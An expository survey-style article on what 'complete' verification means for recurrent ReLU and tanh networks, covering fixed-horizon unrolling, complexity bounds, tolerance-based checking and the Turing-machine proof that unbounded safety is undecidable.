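# What completeness can mean when verifying recurrent neural networks over unbounded sequences

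## Recurrent networks, unbounded properties and the meaning of "complete"

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from that item and the previous hidden state, so its output can depend on everything it has read so far. Engineers use such networks in speech recognition, machine translation and health applications, and researchers have also trained them as controllers that pick an action at every time step. The number of steps a controller will run is often not known in advance.

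Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property, such as never issuing a command outside a safe range. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and looks for a proof or a counterexample. For ordinary networks, which have no hidden state, several verifiers are "complete", meaning that given enough time they always find one or the other. Developers use the same word for recurrent networks, where it can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the verifier gives a definite answer only about, say, the first ten steps, which leaves out most of what the operator of a long-running controller wants to know.

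### The step map and the safety question

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, treats a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states and a state-transition function. That function is the step map: it takes the hidden state and one input to the next hidden state. With the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone, the step map is

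hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state after t steps and xₜ is the input at step t. The matrix W weights the old state, the matrix U weights the new input, and b is a constant vector. The entries of W, U and b are rational numbers and stay the same at every step. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula without b, starts from h₀ = 0, and obtains the output by passing the state through one more layer.

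A safety question also needs three sets: the states in which the network may start (I), the inputs it may receive at each step (X), and the bad states it must never enter (B). Each set is defined by a finite number of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For example, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1 restrict every input to between 0 and 1. A requirement on the output is also a requirement on the hidden state, because the state determines the output.

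In one variant, studied by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, the network receives no input after the start, so only the initial state varies. In another, studied by Akintunde and colleagues, the input comes from an environment that reacts to the network's actions. The environment's state and the hidden state then form one larger state with its own step map, and the safety question has the same form as before.

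The horizon is the largest number of steps that a verification question covers. For a fixed horizon T, safety is the statement

Safe(T): for all h₀ in I, all x₁, …, x_T in X and all t ≤ T, the state hₜ lies outside B.

An unbounded property must hold after every finite number of steps, with no horizon given. Unbounded safety is

for all T, Safe(T).

The two differ by one quantifier, but it is of a different kind from the rest. With T = 3 and one number per input, Safe(3) concerns the starting state and three unknown real numbers, and one can write the whole question as a finite formula of linear arithmetic. "For all T" ranges over whole numbers and makes the list of unknowns arbitrarily long, so it does not directly give a single formula of that sort. Bournez and colleagues define their two reachability problems in this way, one with "some t" and the other with "some t up to T", and adding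 the bound is enough to make the undecidable problem decidable.

A toy network in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) shows that safety can depend on the horizon T. Its single memory cell adds each input to the running total and replaces any negative result with zero. Inputs lie between −3 and 3, and an output of 16 or more counts as bad. With a horizon of 5, the network is safe because five inputs of at most 3 add up to at most 15. With a horizon of 6 and the same weights, input range and threshold, it is unsafe because six inputs of 3 give 18.

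### The halving network

A network can also be safe at every horizon, in which case the difficulty is proving it. One example is the halving network, which has a single hidden number h that starts at 0 and becomes ReLU(h/2 + x) at each step, with each input x between 0 and 1. In the general formula, W is 1/2, U is 1 and b is 0. The ReLU has no effect here because h/2 + x is never negative.

Raising an input never lowers a later state, so h is largest when every input is 1. It then runs through 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The distance to 2 obeys

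2 − hₜ = 2 − (hₜ₋₁/2 + 1) = (2 − hₜ₋₁)/2

so it starts at 2 and halves at each step. Hence

hₜ = 2 − 2^(1−t)

which approaches 2 and never reaches it. Smaller inputs fill in everything below: multiplying all the inputs by one factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the state by the same factor. After t steps the possible states are therefore exactly the numbers from 0 to 2 − 2^(1−t), and over all lengths together they are the numbers from 0 up to 2, with 2 itself left out.

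Now consider two questions:

- Can h reach 2?
- Can h reach 2.1?

In exact arithmetic, the state never reaches 2 or 2.1. Checking the first thousand steps confirms this only for those steps. The state always stays more than 0.1 below 2.1, but its distance from 2 shrinks towards zero. An analysis that overestimates the state by 0.001 can still rule out 2.1, but it cannot rule out 2 from step 11 onwards, when the true gap falls to 2^(−10), slightly less than 0.001. A computer that rounds its results may even compute a state of exactly 2.

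### Sound, complete, decidable, semi-decidable

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example of a sound method failing to prove a true property. The example is a recurrent network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output is 0 at every step. Bound propagation, a fast method that keeps only an upper and a lower limit for each number, does not track how the inputs depend on one another. Its upper limits for the output are 1, 2 and 3 after the first three steps. These limits are correct, but they cannot prove that the output is at most 2 at step 3, so the method returns "unknown".

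A verifier is complete for a stated class of questions if, given enough time and memory, it always ends with a correct yes or no. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm is both sound and complete for the whole class. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm always confirms one of the two answers when that answer is true, but may run forever otherwise. Whether a ReLU recurrent network can behave unsafely over unlimited time is semi-decidable, because a verifier can check T = 1, then T = 2, then T = 3, and so on, and will eventually find any input sequence that leads to a bad state. On the halving network, this search never stops for either 2 or 2.1.

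Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define completeness differently in *No Soundness in the Real World*, though they note that other terminology exists. They let a verifier return true, false or unknown, and call it complete if it returns true whenever the property is true. A program that always answers "true" is complete under this definition. As they point out, so is a plain search for counterexamples that answers "true" when it finds none. Neither program is complete under the stricter definition, because each gives some wrong answers.

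### Where the usual meaning comes from

The expectation that a complete verifier settles everything comes from feed-forward networks, which pass their input once through a fixed stack of layers. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states the standard problem for networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, which is to decide whether some input satisfying given linear inequalities leads to an output satisfying a second set of linear inequalities. If the second set describes the bad outputs, "no" means the network is safe.

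Exact answers are possible because each ReLU has only two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. When the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether that region contains a solution. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns of modes, so a program can in principle check them all and return a correct yes or no. Thirty ReLUs already allow about a billion patterns. Practical verifiers are much more selective about which patterns they examine, but their guarantee still depends on the number of patterns being finite.

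The problem is NP-complete. A "yes" answer has a short certificate, the right pattern, but every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The argument for membership in NP set no limit on the size of the input it guessed, and the hardness argument's encoding of true and false as real numbers was flawed. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Bollig proves the broader result that any statement about ReLU feed-forward networks in linear real arithmetic is decidable, with "for all" and "there exists" in any order. This covers robustness to small changes in the input and the equivalence of two networks.

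Even here, "complete" means that a verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. The field's annual contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), awards 10 points for correctly determining whether a property holds or is violated, deducts 150 for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a timeout or an "unknown". A complete verifier can therefore time out on a hard instance and score zero while still being complete.

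### What the word leaves open for recurrent networks

Readers easily carry this meaning over to recurrent networks. In the competition report of Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, list recurrent networks among the architectures it supports. They also describe the tool as complete on ReLU-based networks, meaning that it always reaches a verdict of true or false given enough time. A recurrent network with ReLU activations seems to fit that description, which gives no bound on sequence length. Someone who combines the two statements could conclude that PyRAT can decide safety over sequences of any length, which no algorithm can do for all such networks in exact arithmetic.

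The competition's query format makes a narrower reading natural. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the new version of that format. Each input has a declared shape, given as a list of whole numbers, and the constraints contain no quantifiers. A query that takes a whole sequence as input therefore fixes the sequence's length, and "for all T" has no direct translation.

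A claim of completeness therefore has to specify the class of networks as well as the horizon. Bollig shows that if networks may mix ReLU with the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the general verification problem is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, even for feed-forward networks. Bollig lists the decidability of Tarski's problem as unknown. A proof that a method is complete for ReLU networks does not guarantee that it is complete for tanh networks.

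The arithmetic matters just as much, because verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds. As Szász and colleagues note, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Version 1.0 of the query format did not let users specify the number type, so two verifiers could correctly return opposite answers to what looked like the same query. Roy and colleagues fix this by attaching a number type to every declared input and output.

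Akintunde and colleagues also restrict the class of properties. They allow "or" between the linear constraints in a specification but not "and", because their procedure needs the negation of each constraint as a set of linear constraints that all hold together. They claim that the procedure is sound and complete only for executions of bounded length. Hosseini and colleagues use "complete" more loosely. They call an exact method at a fixed horizon "sound and complete", which agrees with the strict definition, but later in the same paper they call a search complete although it can only return "false" or "unknown". Their argument shows that every "false" is correct, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that the search will return a definite answer.

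We can assess a completeness claim about a recurrent network only if we know which networks, arithmetic, properties and horizon it covers. Four more terms are enough to sort the claims made in practice. Unrolling copies the step map once per time step, which gives an equivalent feed-forward network for a fixed horizon. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave. If it also contains no bad state, the network is safe for sequences of every length. A template is a family of candidate invariants of one fixed form with adjustable numbers, such as boxes with unknown bounds. Fixed-width arithmetic stores every number in a set number of bits, in fixed or floating point.

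| Kind of completeness | What the claim fixes | What the verifier must always deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a horizon | The number of steps, T | A correct yes or no about the first T steps |
| Over all lengths, in exact arithmetic | Only the networks and the properties | A correct yes or no about every number of steps |
| Relative to a template | The form of the invariant | An invariant of that form that proves the property, or a correct report that none exists |
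| One-sided | Which of the two answers counts | That answer whenever it is true; otherwise perhaps "unknown", or no end |
| In fixed-width arithmetic | The number format and the order of operations | A correct yes or no about every number of steps, for the network with its rounding |

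## Complete answers up to a fixed number of steps

For a recurrent ReLU network run for a fixed number of steps T, a verifier can be sound and complete in the strict sense. The T steps involve a finite number of ReLUs, so the exact methods for feed-forward networks apply. However, the problem grows with T, and a correct answer about T steps does not establish whether the property holds at step T + 1.

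### Turning T steps into one finite problem

Akintunde and colleagues' tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the network in one of two layouts. "Input on start" multiplies all the inputs by the matrix U at the beginning and carries each result forward to the time step that uses it. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one by U at the time step that uses it. Akintunde and colleagues prove that both layouts give exactly the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of the chosen length.

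The unrolled network then becomes a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), a list of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets one such unknown, d, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose that z goes into the ReLU, y comes out, and z always lies between −M and M for some number M. Four linear constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ M·d,  y ≤ z + M·(1 − d)

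When d = 1, the constraints force y = z, which is possible only if z ≥ 0. When d = 0, they force y = 0, which is possible only if z ≤ 0. A suitable M exists whenever the initial states and inputs are bounded, because the state then stays bounded over T steps.

The verifier adds the constraints for the initial states, the inputs and the bad states, and uses a solver to check whether they can all hold together. Any solution contains an initial state and T inputs that lead to a bad state, so the violation is real. If no solution exists, no such run exists, and the network is safe at step T. The solver always reaches one of these two outcomes, because the 0-or-1 unknowns have only finitely many settings. Repeating the check for every t up to T decides Safe(T).

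On the halving network with T = 3, the unrolled formula is

h₃ = x₃ + x₂/2 + x₁/4

When every input is at most 1, h₃ is at most 1.75. If the solver is asked whether h₃ can be 1.8 or more, it finds no solution, which proves that h₃ stays below 1.8 for these inputs.

RNSVerify's encoding repeats a lot of computation because a controller's action at step n depends on everything it has observed so far, and the tool adds a new unrolled network of length n for every n. In a test with a 16-unit network that balances a pendulum, the encoding grew from 273 variables for one step to 4,970 for eight steps with input on demand, and to 11,130 with input on start. At eight steps, the solver answered every question in under a second with the smaller encoding and in roughly four to twelve minutes with the larger one. But solving time does not always increase with the number of steps. With input on demand,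 one question took 32 seconds at seven steps and 0.7 seconds at eight.

In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) removed the repetition with a recursive encoding. It defines the state at step t directly from the state at step t − 1 and the new input, so each further step adds one more copy of the same constraints. Hosseini and colleagues later proved that the number of unknowns in such an encoding grows only linearly with T. They also extended the method to several agents and to every bounded formula of linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "at the next step" and "until". The extended method allows constraints to be joined with "and", which RNSVerify does not.

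### What a pass leaves open

In the halving network, h cannot reach the threshold 2 − 2^(−T) within T steps, but it can reach it exactly at step T + 1. For example, when T = 4 the threshold is 1.9375, which h can first reach at step five. Passing a check that covers T steps therefore guarantees nothing about the next step, however large T is.

For the thresholds 2 and 2.1, the network passes at every T, but these separate checks don't prove the property for all lengths. The check at T shows that a sum of T terms stays below the threshold. The check at T + 1 adds one more term, and the solver treats it as a new problem. A person can see the pattern and prove all the cases at once, but the fixed-horizon method doesn't search for one. According to the overview of methods by Hosseini and colleagues, checking finite paths can refute a claim that something always holds but can never prove it.

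Raising T one step at a time still finds every violation eventually, which is why violations are semi-decidable. A simpler search, which needs no solver, lists rational starting states one by one and runs the network from each for more and more steps. Bournez and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks that take no input after the start, if any real starting state leads to a bad state, then some rational one does too, so the search doesn't need to try irrational states. With every ReLU fixed in the mode it has along the run from the real state, the conditions for reaching the bad state are linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If such a system has a real solution, it also has a rational one, and the number of digits needed to write it is at most polynomial in the size of the system. Inputs at later steps only add unknowns to the system, so the same argument applies.

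On a safe network, both searches run forever. Even after a search has checked a million horizons without finding a violation, there may be one at the next horizon or none at all. The search could stop only if the user knew a horizon long enough that checking up to it would prove safety for sequences of every length. Such a horizon exists for networks in fixed-width arithmetic.

### How the cost grows with the horizon

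Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem against the length of its description, which here includes the horizon. A horizon of one million takes 20 digits to write in binary and a million marks in unary, which uses one mark per step. A run of a million steps is therefore about as long as the unary description but much longer than the binary one, so the same verification question can belong to different complexity classes depending on how the horizon is written.

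Bournez and colleagues showed that, with T written in unary, it is NP-complete to decide whether an iterated ReLU network of width 4 can reach a bad state within T steps. Each hidden layer of such a network has at most four neurons, and the network's output becomes its next input. When the answer is "yes", a rational starting state serves as a short certificate, which a program can check by running the network for T steps in exact arithmetic.

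With T in binary, the question is NEXP-complete. NEXP, also written NEXPTIME, is the exponential counterpart of NP, with certificates and checking times that may be exponentially long. Here the run is exponentially long compared with the description, and the starting state may have exponentially many digits. If the starting state were fixed rather than freely chosen, a program could simulate the run in exponential time without guessing.

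Both hardness results hold because such a network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The result for binary T is stronger than NP-completeness, because NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, whereas NP-complete problems have none only if P does not equal NP.

Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Bournez and colleagues consider approximating the lowest value that an output can take within T steps. For any permitted error below 1/4, this is NP-hard when T is written in unary and NEXP-hard when T is written in binary.

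Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, found a similar split for another kind of sequence model. Each layer of a state space model updates its state by multiplying the old state by a matrix and adding a term that depends on the current input. Nonlinear layers then compute the output. Alsmann and Lange ask whether any sequence of at most n symbols makes the model accept, meaning its final output is 1.

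This problem is NP-complete when n is written in unary. It is in NP because a program can check a candidate sequence by running the model on it. Alsmann and Lange prove hardness by encoding the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether some columns of a given matrix add up to a given target. Each input symbol adds one column to the state, and the output layers check that the total matches the target and that no column occurs twice.

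With n in binary, the problem is in NEXP, but its exact complexity is not known. Alsmann and Lange prove that it is PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, whose matrix is diagonal and may change with the input. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For the proof, they build a model that checks formulas of linear temporal logic. The shortest sequence that satisfies such a formula may be exponentially long, but its length takes few digits to write in binary. To handle "until", the model must multiply the old state by a value that depends on the current input. Time-invariant models cannot do this directly because they use the same matrix at every step, so the proof does not cover them.

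| Model | Horizon in unary | Horizon in binary |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated ReLU networks of width 4 | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Diagonal state space models | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Time-invariant state space models | NP-complete | NP-hard, in NEXP |

A richer property language can also make verification harder. Bounded formulas of computation tree logic, for example, can mix "on every path" with "on some path". Hosseini and Lomuscio cite a result that verifying them is PSPACE-hard even when the controller has no memory. The known upper bound is coNEXP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long certificates.

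All these results concern the worst case. The networks that Bournez and colleagues construct magnify small differences, because moving the simulated machine's tape by one cell multiplies a number by 4. The halving network instead halves the effect of the past at every step. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never increase distances are easier to verify over long horizons, but they have not proved it.

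### Run times on Lunar Lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags in unpredictable wind. The controller was a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. They checked whether the craft's tilt was guaranteed to be below a given limit after exactly t steps. They tried limits of 6, 9 and 18 degrees and stopped any run that reached 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

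The three methods were RNSVerify's unrolling, the recursive encoding on its own, and their own combination, which tries bound propagation first. If that fails, the combination uses the recursive encoding with the bounds already computed. Whenever the bounds show that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, the method fixes that ReLU's mode in advance, which leaves the solver one fewer choice. On the halving network this would remove every choice and leave an ordinary linear program, since no ReLU there receives a negative input.

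The table gives the range of run times, in seconds, over the three tilt limits.

| Step t | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 2 | 195–211 | 13–20 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 4 | 1,725–1,829 | 49–60 | 33–39 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 148–186 | 99–108 |
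| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 9 | over 10,000 | 767–947 | 235–476 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

RNSVerify is still complete at step 6, but it gave no answer there within the time limit. Its running time grew by a factor of 4.5 to 5 from step 4 to step 5, and at that rate step 6 would take ten hours or more. Bound propagation is incomplete, but it settled every question at steps 1 and 2 almost at once. It settled one of the three questions at step 3 and none after that.

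The recursive encoding made the largest difference: at step 5 it was about 100 times as fast as RNSVerify. Hosseini and colleagues say their combined method was faster still, by around an order of magnitude at the larger horizons, but their figures for step 10 show a factor of about four. The recursive encoding's time still roughly doubled from step 9 to step 10. Better encodings have raised the practical limit by several steps without changing the guarantee.

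Each row covers a single step, so a claim about the whole period up to step 10 needs all ten answers. For the 18-degree limit, the combined method takes about 21 minutes in total, and the recursive encoding alone takes about 56. The answers are exact only for a simplified lander, because Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the simulator's equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations before verification.

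### Tanh and sigmoid units

Everything so far relies on ReLU being made of straight pieces. Many recurrent networks instead use curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Both are built from the exponential function; for example, sigmoid(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1). The standard long short-term memory network (LSTM) uses both. Its sigmoid "gates" control how much old memory the network keeps and how much new content it adds, and tanh limits the size of that content.

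These functions have no modes to enumerate, and exact calculation with fractions fails after a single step because the tanh of a nonzero rational number is never rational. A program can still compute the new state to any number of digits, and if the state differs from a threshold, enough digits will determine which side it is on. But no number of digits can prove that the two are exactly equal. A complete verifier would need to recognise such equalities, including those between long expressions with many nested exponentials.

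This leads to a question from the logician Alfred Tarski, who asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalence that Bollig describes, but the two directions of the proof do not cover the same networks.

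In one direction, an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks with sigmoid and tanh units. One can replace each y = sigmoid(x) by the equation (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and treat tanh in the same way. In the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to express multiplication and exponentials using only what a network can compute. They do this through the natural logarithm, which turns products into sums. For x between 0 and 1,

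ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(ReLU(x) + 1)

The last term is a separate activation function called NLReLU, which standard LSTMs do not use. A solution to Tarski's problem would therefore be enough to exactly verify networks that use only sigmoid and tanh, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, so exact LSTM verification could be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

*Verisig* (2018), which introduces a method for verifying systems with neural controllers, shows that exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For networks with a single hidden layer, it proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions about the weights, and notes that similar results hold for tanh. One step of the simplest tanh recurrent network has this single-layer form, so the difficulty begins at the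 second step, when one tanh feeds another. An LSTM lacks that form even in its first step, because it multiplies gates by memory and then applies tanh to the result. In 2026, Bournez and colleagues still described exact verification with functions like sigmoid and tanh as resting on contested hypotheses.

### Answers up to a tolerance

The usual way out is to tolerate a small error. Bournez and colleagues define δ-robust verification for a chosen rational number δ > 0:

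- If some run comes within δ of the bad states in at most T steps, the verifier must answer "reachable".
- If every run stays more than 2δ away from the bad states for all T steps, it must answer "unreachable".
- In between, either answer will do.

Computer scientists call this a promise problem, because the verifier has to be right only on questions that fall under one of the first two rules. The gap between δ and 2δ lets a program calculate approximately, without ever having to decide whether two values are exactly equal. The program can compute the state with an error of at most δ/4 and count it as reaching the bad states if the computed distance is at most 1.5δ. A state within δ of the bad states then has a computed distance of at most 1.25δ, and a state more than 2δ away has one above 1.75δ.

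An "unreachable" answer proves that the network is safe up to T with a margin of more than δ, but a "reachable" answer shows only that some run comes within 2δ of a bad state, so it may be a false alarm. On the halving network with threshold 2 and δ = 0.01, the verifier must answer "unreachable" up to T = 6, when the state is still about 0.031 short of 2. At T = 7 the distance is about 0.016, and either answer is acceptable. From T = 8 the distance is below 0.01 and the verifier must answer "reachable", although h never reaches 2. With threshold 2.1, it must answer "unreachable" at every horizon.

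The tolerance makes the problem decidable, but Bournez and colleagues prove that δ-robust verification is still NP-complete at width 6 when T is written in unary. Their theorem covers tanh, sigmoid and most other common activation functions. The hardness carries over from ReLU because a tanh network with two extra neurons per layer can approximate a ReLU network of width 4 as closely as the proof requires. The theorem applies to ordinary layers with one activation function, so it does not directly cover LSTMs, whose gates multiply signals.

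Longer horizons also require more precision, because if each step can magnify an error by a factor L, then T steps can magnify it by L^T. The number of digits needed therefore grows in proportion to T, which is polynomial in the length of the question if T is written in unary but can be exponential if T is written in binary. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the problem is NEXP-complete in the binary case, as it is for exact ReLU networks.

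## Why no verifier is complete for rational weights and unlimited length

Searching one horizon after another never ends on a safe network. For ReLU networks with rational weights and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can recognise every safe network as safe. The proof turns any computer program into a recurrent network that reaches a bad state exactly when the program stops. A complete verifier could then determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

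### A stack inside one hidden number

A program may need any amount of memory, but a recurrent network has a fixed number of hidden units. The proof therefore stores the memory in the digits of a single hidden unit's value, which in exact arithmetic can have as many digits as the computation needs.

The memory is a stack, a list of bits that changes only at its top. Pushing a bit puts it on top, and popping removes the top bit. To write a stack as a number, list its bits from the top down, replace each 0 by the digit 1 and each 1 by the digit 3, and read the result as digits after the point in base 4. The stack u₁, …, uₙ, with u₁ on top, becomes

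s = (2u₁ + 1)/4 + (2u₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2uₙ + 1)/4ⁿ

The stack 1, 0 has the digits 3 and 1, so s = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The empty stack is 0.

In the base-4 code, a stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. A formula can therefore rise gradually from 0 to 1 in the gap between 1/2 and 3/4 and still equal the top digit for every stack. Ordinary binary would not work because its first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump.

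| Operation | Formula | Result for s = 13/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | 4·ReLU(s − 1/2) − 4·ReLU(s − 3/4) | 5/4 − 1/4 = 1 |
| Pop | 4s − 1 − 2·(top bit) | 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the stack 0 |
| Push bit b | s/4 + (2b + 1)/4 | for b = 0: 29/64, the stack 0, 1, 0 |
| Test for a non-empty stack | ReLU(4s) − ReLU(4s − 1) | 13/4 − 9/4 = 1 |

Popping once more turns 1/4 into 0, which represents the empty stack, and the last formula gives 0 for it. Bournez and colleagues use equivalent formulas for reading and popping. They credit the use of the digits 1 and 3 to Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who built the first networks of this kind in the early 1990s.

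### From two stacks to the halting problem

A Turing machine has a finite number of control states and a head that moves along an endless tape of cells. At each step, the control state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves and which control state comes next. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

Two stacks can hold the tape. The left stack contains the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest on top. The right stack contains the cell under the head and everything to its right, and an empty stack stands for blank tape. Suppose the left stack holds 0, stored as 1/4, and the right stack holds 1 on top of 0, stored as 13/16. If the rule is to replace the 1 with a 0 and move right, the network pops the right stack, which leaves 1/4. It then pushes a 0 onto the left stack, which gives 1/16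 + 1/4 = 5/16, the code for two 0s.

The network must also apply the matching rule and no other. It keeps one hidden number for each control state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest. If q is the number for a rule's control state, and m is 1 when the symbol matches and 0 otherwise, then g = ReLU(q + m − 1) is 1 only when both match. For any result v between 0 and 1,

ReLU(v + g − 1)

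equals v when g = 1 and 0 when g = 0. The network adds up these values over all the rules, and only the matching rule contributes. A ReLU layer cannot multiply v by g, but it doesn't need to. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing computability with neural nets*, already used negative values in this way and called them "inhibitors".

For any Turing machine, suppose its network starts in the single state that encodes the machine's starting configuration and receives no input. A state is bad if the number for the halting control state is at least 1. All the weights are rational, and linear inequalities define both the set of starting states and the set of bad states, so this is an ordinary unbounded safety question. The network is unsafe exactly when the machine halts.

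A complete verifier would therefore decide whether any given program halts. Suppose a program H could do that. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if P halts, and halts if P runs forever. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so neither H nor a complete verifier can exist.

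The network in this proof has only one possible run, and a program can simulate it exactly for any number of steps. But no general method can decide whether a run that has not yet reached a bad state ever will.

This construction uses several layers of ReLUs for each machine step, but the result also holds for the basic step map's single layer. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) starts from a single-layer network that Siegelmann and Sontag published in 1995, whose 886 units simulate any Turing machine at one machine step per time step. Each unit clips its value z to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped value equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so two ReLU units can replace each original unit. The 1991 network had fewer than 100,000 units, and its unary code made it exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. *On The Computational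 Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) describes a network of about 1,000 units and proves that the running time can be proportional to the machine's.

Bournez and colleagues classify unbounded reachability as RE-complete, where RE is the class of semi-decidable problems. This means that unbounded reachability is semi-decidable and that every other semi-decidable problem can be translated into it.

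First, no algorithm can confirm every safe network as safe. If one could, a verifier could run it alongside the search for violations, and one of the two would always finish. So every sound verifier fails to prove some safe networks safe, even with unlimited time and memory.

The other consequence is that no computable formula can give, for every network, a horizon long enough to determine whether the network is safe on sequences of every length. If such a formula existed, a verifier could decide safety by checking the network up to that horizon.

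### Four units per layer, and a flag for invalid states

The network that Bournez and colleagues construct has only four numbers in its state, all between 0 and 1. One number holds the left stack. Another holds the right stack, with a few extra digits in front that encode the control state (two base-4 digits are enough for 16 states), so the control state doesn't need its own unit. The third number is scratch space, and the fourth is a flag.

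Even when the network is fixed, no algorithm can decide, for every starting state, whether it will reach a bad state. A universal Turing machine reads the description of another machine from its tape and simulates that machine. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore run any program without changing its weights, because the program is encoded in the starting state.

The flag deals with starting states that do not encode any tape. Users of verifiers usually give the initial states as a box, for example all states within 0.01 of a measured one, and a box is unsafe if any point in it leads to a bad state. Almost no point in a box is a valid code. For example, 5/8 lies in the gap between the codes for stacks with 0 on top and those for stacks with 1 on top. The formula for the top bit gives 1/2, which matches no rule. From then on the network's behavior is unrelated to the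 Turing machine, and it might reach a bad state. If the machine halts on no tape, a verifier would still be correct to report the box as unsafe, and the reduction would fail.

Correcting the starting state first is not possible. A ReLU network is continuous, and the codes of endless tapes have gaps between them at every scale. A continuous function from a box into such a set must send the whole box to one point. So the network leaves invalid states as they are and marks them. For a stack value s, it computes z = 4s and the error

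e = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|)

where |z − 5/2| is itself a sum of two ReLUs. This error is 0 exactly when z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which means that the leading digit is valid. The new flag is the larger of the old flag and the error, so it can rise but never fall. The definition of a bad state then requires both that the machine has halted and that the flag is 0.

Bournez and colleagues work through the starting value 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4. Its leading digit is 0, so z = 1/2 and the error e is 1/2. The flag rises to 1/2 in the first step and never drops below that, so this run can never count as bad. The starting value 5/8 also gives an error of 1/2.

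No finite ReLU network can check infinitely many digits at once, so this one checks each digit just before using it. An invalid digit far along the tape may go undetected if the machine never reaches it, but then it doesn't affect the run.

The undecidability proof starts from one valid state, and the flag stays at 0 throughout. The flag matters for the fixed-horizon hardness results, which concern whether some tape makes the machine halt within the horizon and so require a range of starting states.

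Tolerating a small error does not help either when the number of steps is unlimited. Bournez and colleagues show that, in that case, no algorithm can approximate the lowest value an output ever takes to within any fixed error below 1/4.

### An input sequence that spells out a computation

In the stack construction, the network carries out the computation itself, regardless of its input. Alsmann and Lange instead prove undecidability for state space models by having the input sequence describe a complete computation, which the model only checks.

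The proof uses two-counter machines, also called Minsky machines, which have control states and two counters that hold whole numbers. Such a machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that is above zero, or test whether a counter is zero. The halting problem is undecidable for these machines, as it is for Turing machines.

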